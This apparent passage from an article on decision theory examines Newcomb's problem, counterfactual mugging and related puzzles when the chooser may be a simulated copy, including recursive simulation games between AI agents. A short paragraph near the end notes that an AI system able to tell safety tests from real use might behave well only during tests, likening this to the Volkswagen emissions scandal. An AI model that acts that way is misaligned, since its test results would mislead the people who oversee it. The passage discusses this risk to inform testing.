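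Aaronson noticed that Dr. Evil's case seems to conflict with the simulation argument. Dr. Evil should surrender only if a duplicate cares about what happens to itself, whereas the player in Newcomb's problem should take one box only if a copy cares about what happens to the original. Aaronson concluded that nobody can accept both arguments without finding an essential difference between the cases. One such difference is that the duplicate faces torture, while the player's copy has nothing of its own to gain or lose. Someone who cares mostly about herself, but at least a thousandth as much about her original, could therefore surrender in the first case and take one box in the second.

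### Three imperfect copies

Vilhelm S, a commenter on Aaronson's lecture, noticed that Aaronson had changed Elga's story. In Aaronson's version, the duplicate will die if the real Dr. Evil attacks, but nobody threatens to torture the duplicate. If the man deciding is the duplicate, pressing the button does nothing, and if he is the real Dr. Evil, it only kills someone else. He therefore has no selfish reason to hold back, unless he assumes that both men will do the same thing. Aaronson replied that perfect clones would necessarily make the same choice.

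Neal has an example in which it pays not to treat copies this way. The Predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority. The player and her copies all randomise, each taking one box with probability p. At least two of the three copies take one box with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the real player expects

(3p² − 2p³) × M + (1 − p) × K.

The best value of p is about 0.99983, which leaves a small chance that she takes both boxes. Her expected payoff is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if she always took one. A single copy that takes both boxes can't outvote the other two, so she sometimes collects the extra $1,000 with almost no risk of losing the million.

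A causal decision theorist can reach the same figure from the inside. She has a ¼ chance of being the real player, in which case one-boxing costs her $1,000. Otherwise, her choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The two acts are equally good when

¼ × K = ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × M,

and p = 0.99983 satisfies this equation. Neal takes the example to refute the idea that the player and her copies are one person who necessarily makes one choice.

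The same calculation also allows a much worse outcome. If she is sure that her copies will take both boxes, her own choice can't change the majority, so she takes both boxes too, and the real player leaves with $1,000. She avoids this if she starts with a probability of one-boxing of only slightly more than about 0.017% and shifts towards whichever act looks better. Still, a causal decision theorist who thinks she may be one of several copies doesn't automatically get the million, although she does when there is only one copy.

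Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, call such resting points CDT equilibria. In a CDT equilibrium, the agent can't gain by deviating on one occasion if she keeps to her strategy on all the others, including those she can't tell apart from this one. In Neal's example, always taking both boxes is an equilibrium, and so is taking only one box with probability 0.99983. Finding the best strategy in such problems is computationally intractable in general, so Tewolde and colleagues look for equilibria instead. They compared algorithms on 61 problems and found that regret matching algorithms were usually much faster than standard gradient methods, and reached strategies at least as good.

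Cooper and colleagues ask how far the idea of hidden copies can go, using a Prisoner's Dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora will decide twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between. Dorothea believes that their probabilities of cooperating are related as they would be if, at each decision, Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority five times out of six. If Dorothea reasons as though these simulations existed, she assigns probability 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. CDT then allows the policy that would have looked best in advance.

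This method can approximate any problem in which the prediction varies continuously with the agent's probabilities. That excludes, for example, a Predictor that fills the box unless the agent is certain to take both. Cooper and colleagues also prove that for some discontinuous cases, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will make CDT agree with the best policy. Even where the method works, Dorothea would be adopting the belief that she might be a copy because it leads her to act well. Nobody in her story runs a simulation, so she lacks the reason Neal's player has for believing it.

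### When the boxes are transparent

The player can't tell whether she is the simulated copy by looking into the boxes. To find out how she would respond to two full boxes, a Predictor that works by simulation has to show the copy two full boxes, so the million in front of her may be part of the simulation. Neal (2006) makes the same point about a friend who is there to advise her. The friend may not really be there, and if he is real and understands the situation, he will tell her to take one box.

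This changes CDT's verdict in the transparent Newcomb problem. A causal decision theorist who sees the second box full now leaves the $1,000, whatever she expects to do. The calculations here are illustrative and assume a perfect simulation and thirding. If she expects to take both boxes when the second is full, the real player will find it empty. Anyone who sees it full must therefore be the copy, and leaving the $1,000 will fill the real box. If she expects to leave the $1,000, both she and her copy see a full box. She then has an even chance of being the copy, and one-boxing is better by $499,500, as with an opaque box.

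Simulation also changes counterfactual mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, the Predictor simulates the request it would have made after tails. An agent who hears the request is then equally likely to be the simulated copy after heads, whose agreement earns the real agent $10,000, or the real agent after tails. Paying is therefore worth $4,950 on average, the same as its value before the toss. This argument doesn't apply to the hitchhiker if the driver only reads faces, so a causal decision theorist still refuses to pay once he is safe in town.

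In Bomb, a causal decision theorist can settle on either choice, depending on what she expects to do. Suppose the Predictor shows a bomb to the copy and, as in the earlier illustration, has a one-in-a-million chance of tossing a coin instead of simulating her. If she expects to take Left, she will almost never see a bomb in reality, so when she sees one, she has only about one chance in two million of being the real agent rather than the copy. Taking Left then saves the real agent $100 at an expected cost of $5, if she values her life at $10 million. If she expects to take Right and pay the $100, however, she and her copy both see the bomb, and she has an even chance of burning to death if she switches to Left.

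This softens the objection that an agent who takes Left does so while almost certain that nobody predicted her choice. If the Predictor works by showing bombs to copies of agents, nearly everyone with her disposition who sees a bomb is a copy. She would still have a strong reason to pay if the simulation included the burning.

### Players who are programs

If the player is a program, as in Neal's earlier example, quantum mechanics doesn't stop the Predictor from copying it exactly. Neal considers this a different problem from Newcomb's and isn't sure it has the same answer. One difficulty is whether two identical runs of a program produce two conscious beings or one. If they produce two, Neal asks whether a computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors also produces two. If they produce one, a barely perceptible difference in the colours of the simulated room in one run might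 be enough to produce two.

One-boxing may be the better choice whether the player and the simulation are two beings or one. If they are two, each has an even chance of being the simulation, and one-boxing is better by $499,500 on average. If they are one, a single decision determines both whether the predictor fills the box and what the player takes, and one-boxing is better by $999,000. A causal decision theorist leaves the $1,000 in either case, provided that the simulation cares about the original player's money.

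A program's designers could make sure that it cares about the real world even if it is in a simulation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the players are AI agents that care only about what happens in the real world, even if they are simulated. Such an agent would be influenced by the argument for one-boxing but not by the Philosophy Defense Force's threat of torture. Its uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation is also easier to defend than a human's, because it receives its surroundings as a stream of bits that can, in principle, be the same inside and outside a simulation.

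The same three researchers had studied a simpler case in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), where one player can pay to simulate the other and then respond to what it does. In the newer paper, two players about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma first watch a joint simulation of themselves playing it. One simulation doesn't get them to cooperate, because players who have watched it know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do. Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated players watch a simulation too, and so on, with a small chance at each level that the device won't run another simulation.

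However many simulations a player has watched, it may itself be in one that somebody else is watching. If each further simulation happens with probability p, the player is real with probability 1 − p. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to a repeated game in which each round is followed by another with probability p. The players can then sustain cooperation, for example if both cooperate until they see a defection in a simulation below them. With the payoffs used earlier for Gauthier's players (2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 3 for exploiting a cooperator), a defector gains 1 if it is real and loses 1 if it is simulated, so cooperation can last when p is at least ½. Unfair arrangements and mutual defection remain possible.

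This reason for cooperating doesn't depend on the dispute between CDT and EDT, because a simulated defection would causally affect what the watching players do. It does depend on players being unable to tell that they are in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues are confident that this is possible in simple settings. In one example, Alice and Bob each submit a program that reads a list of numbers and outputs a donation of up to $100,000, and a trusted third party runs them. If the programs instead had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems to simulate them, which would be much harder.

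People who test AI systems have the same difficulty. Tewolde and colleagues note that a safety test in a simulated environment is informative only if the system can't tell the test from real use. They cite the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests. An AI system that could detect tests might likewise behave well only during them.

### What is the simulation for?

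Neal sets aside the worry, which "would in reality loom large", that there may be no real player and no money. Someone with the technology to simulate a person's thoughts could also invent a person, two boxes and a story about a Predictor.

If nothing depends on what happens in such a simulation, it doesn't affect her decision. Let a be her probability of being the real player and b her probability of being a copy whose choice fills a real box. The rest of her probability goes to simulations that have no consequences for anyone. One-boxing is then better for a causal decision theorist when

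bM > aK.

She would take one box even if she were 99% sure that the scene was pointless, as long as she split the other 1% evenly between a and b.

The purpose of the simulation matters more if her choice has other consequences. Suppose there is a probability o that someone is simulating her in order to give a real person $1,000,000 if she takes both boxes. One-boxing is now better only when

(b − o) × M > aK.

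If o is larger than b, she should take both boxes, however small both probabilities are compared with the chance that nothing matters.

The Predictor's track record may not help her to compare them. A copy of a real player has that player's memories, so if the player saw a genuine record, the copy remembers one. But whoever invented a player from scratch could have invented the record too. Elga rules this out by assuming that Dr. Evil is confident nobody can fabricate memories from nothing. Dr. Evil can then be sure that the events he remembers happened, even if he doubts that he is the man who lived through them.

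Elga distinguishes sharply between these two kinds of doubt. A person who knows she has a duplicate can wonder which of the two she is without doubting anything she believes about the rest of the world. If she wonders whether the whole world she knows is an invention, she is doubting nearly everything, and Elga thinks it reasonable to give such a hypothesis very little credence. Kovarik and colleagues similarly contrast their agents with humans. Their agents know who runs the simulations and why, whereas humans who learned they were in a simulation would still have to ask who was running it and what that person's world was like.

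However little credence she gives such hypotheses, she must still divide it between simulators who reward taking one box and simulators who reward taking two. The principle of equal credence applies only within a single world, so it doesn't help her. Adding simulators could also change the odds, as Elga recognises in Dr. Evil's case. Dr. Evil could have prepared for the message by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and facing torture if it surrendered. The Defense Force could respond with thousands that faced torture if they didn't surrender, and he could respond with millions. Elga is uncomfortable with the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race".

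A causal decision theorist who thinks she might be a simulation therefore faces the same problem with opposite predictors as a follower of UDT. She could otherwise ignore No-mega, which rewards people who would refuse to pay the counterfactual mugger, because it has not appeared. But if No-mega works by simulation, it has to simulate the mugger asking her for $100, so the request she hears may be part of that simulation. Suppose No-mega has probability p and the mugger has probability 1 − p, and that each runs one simulation when it needs to know her answer. She pays only if (1 − p) × $4,950 is more than p × $10,000, so p must be below 0.33, the same threshold as for a follower of UDT.
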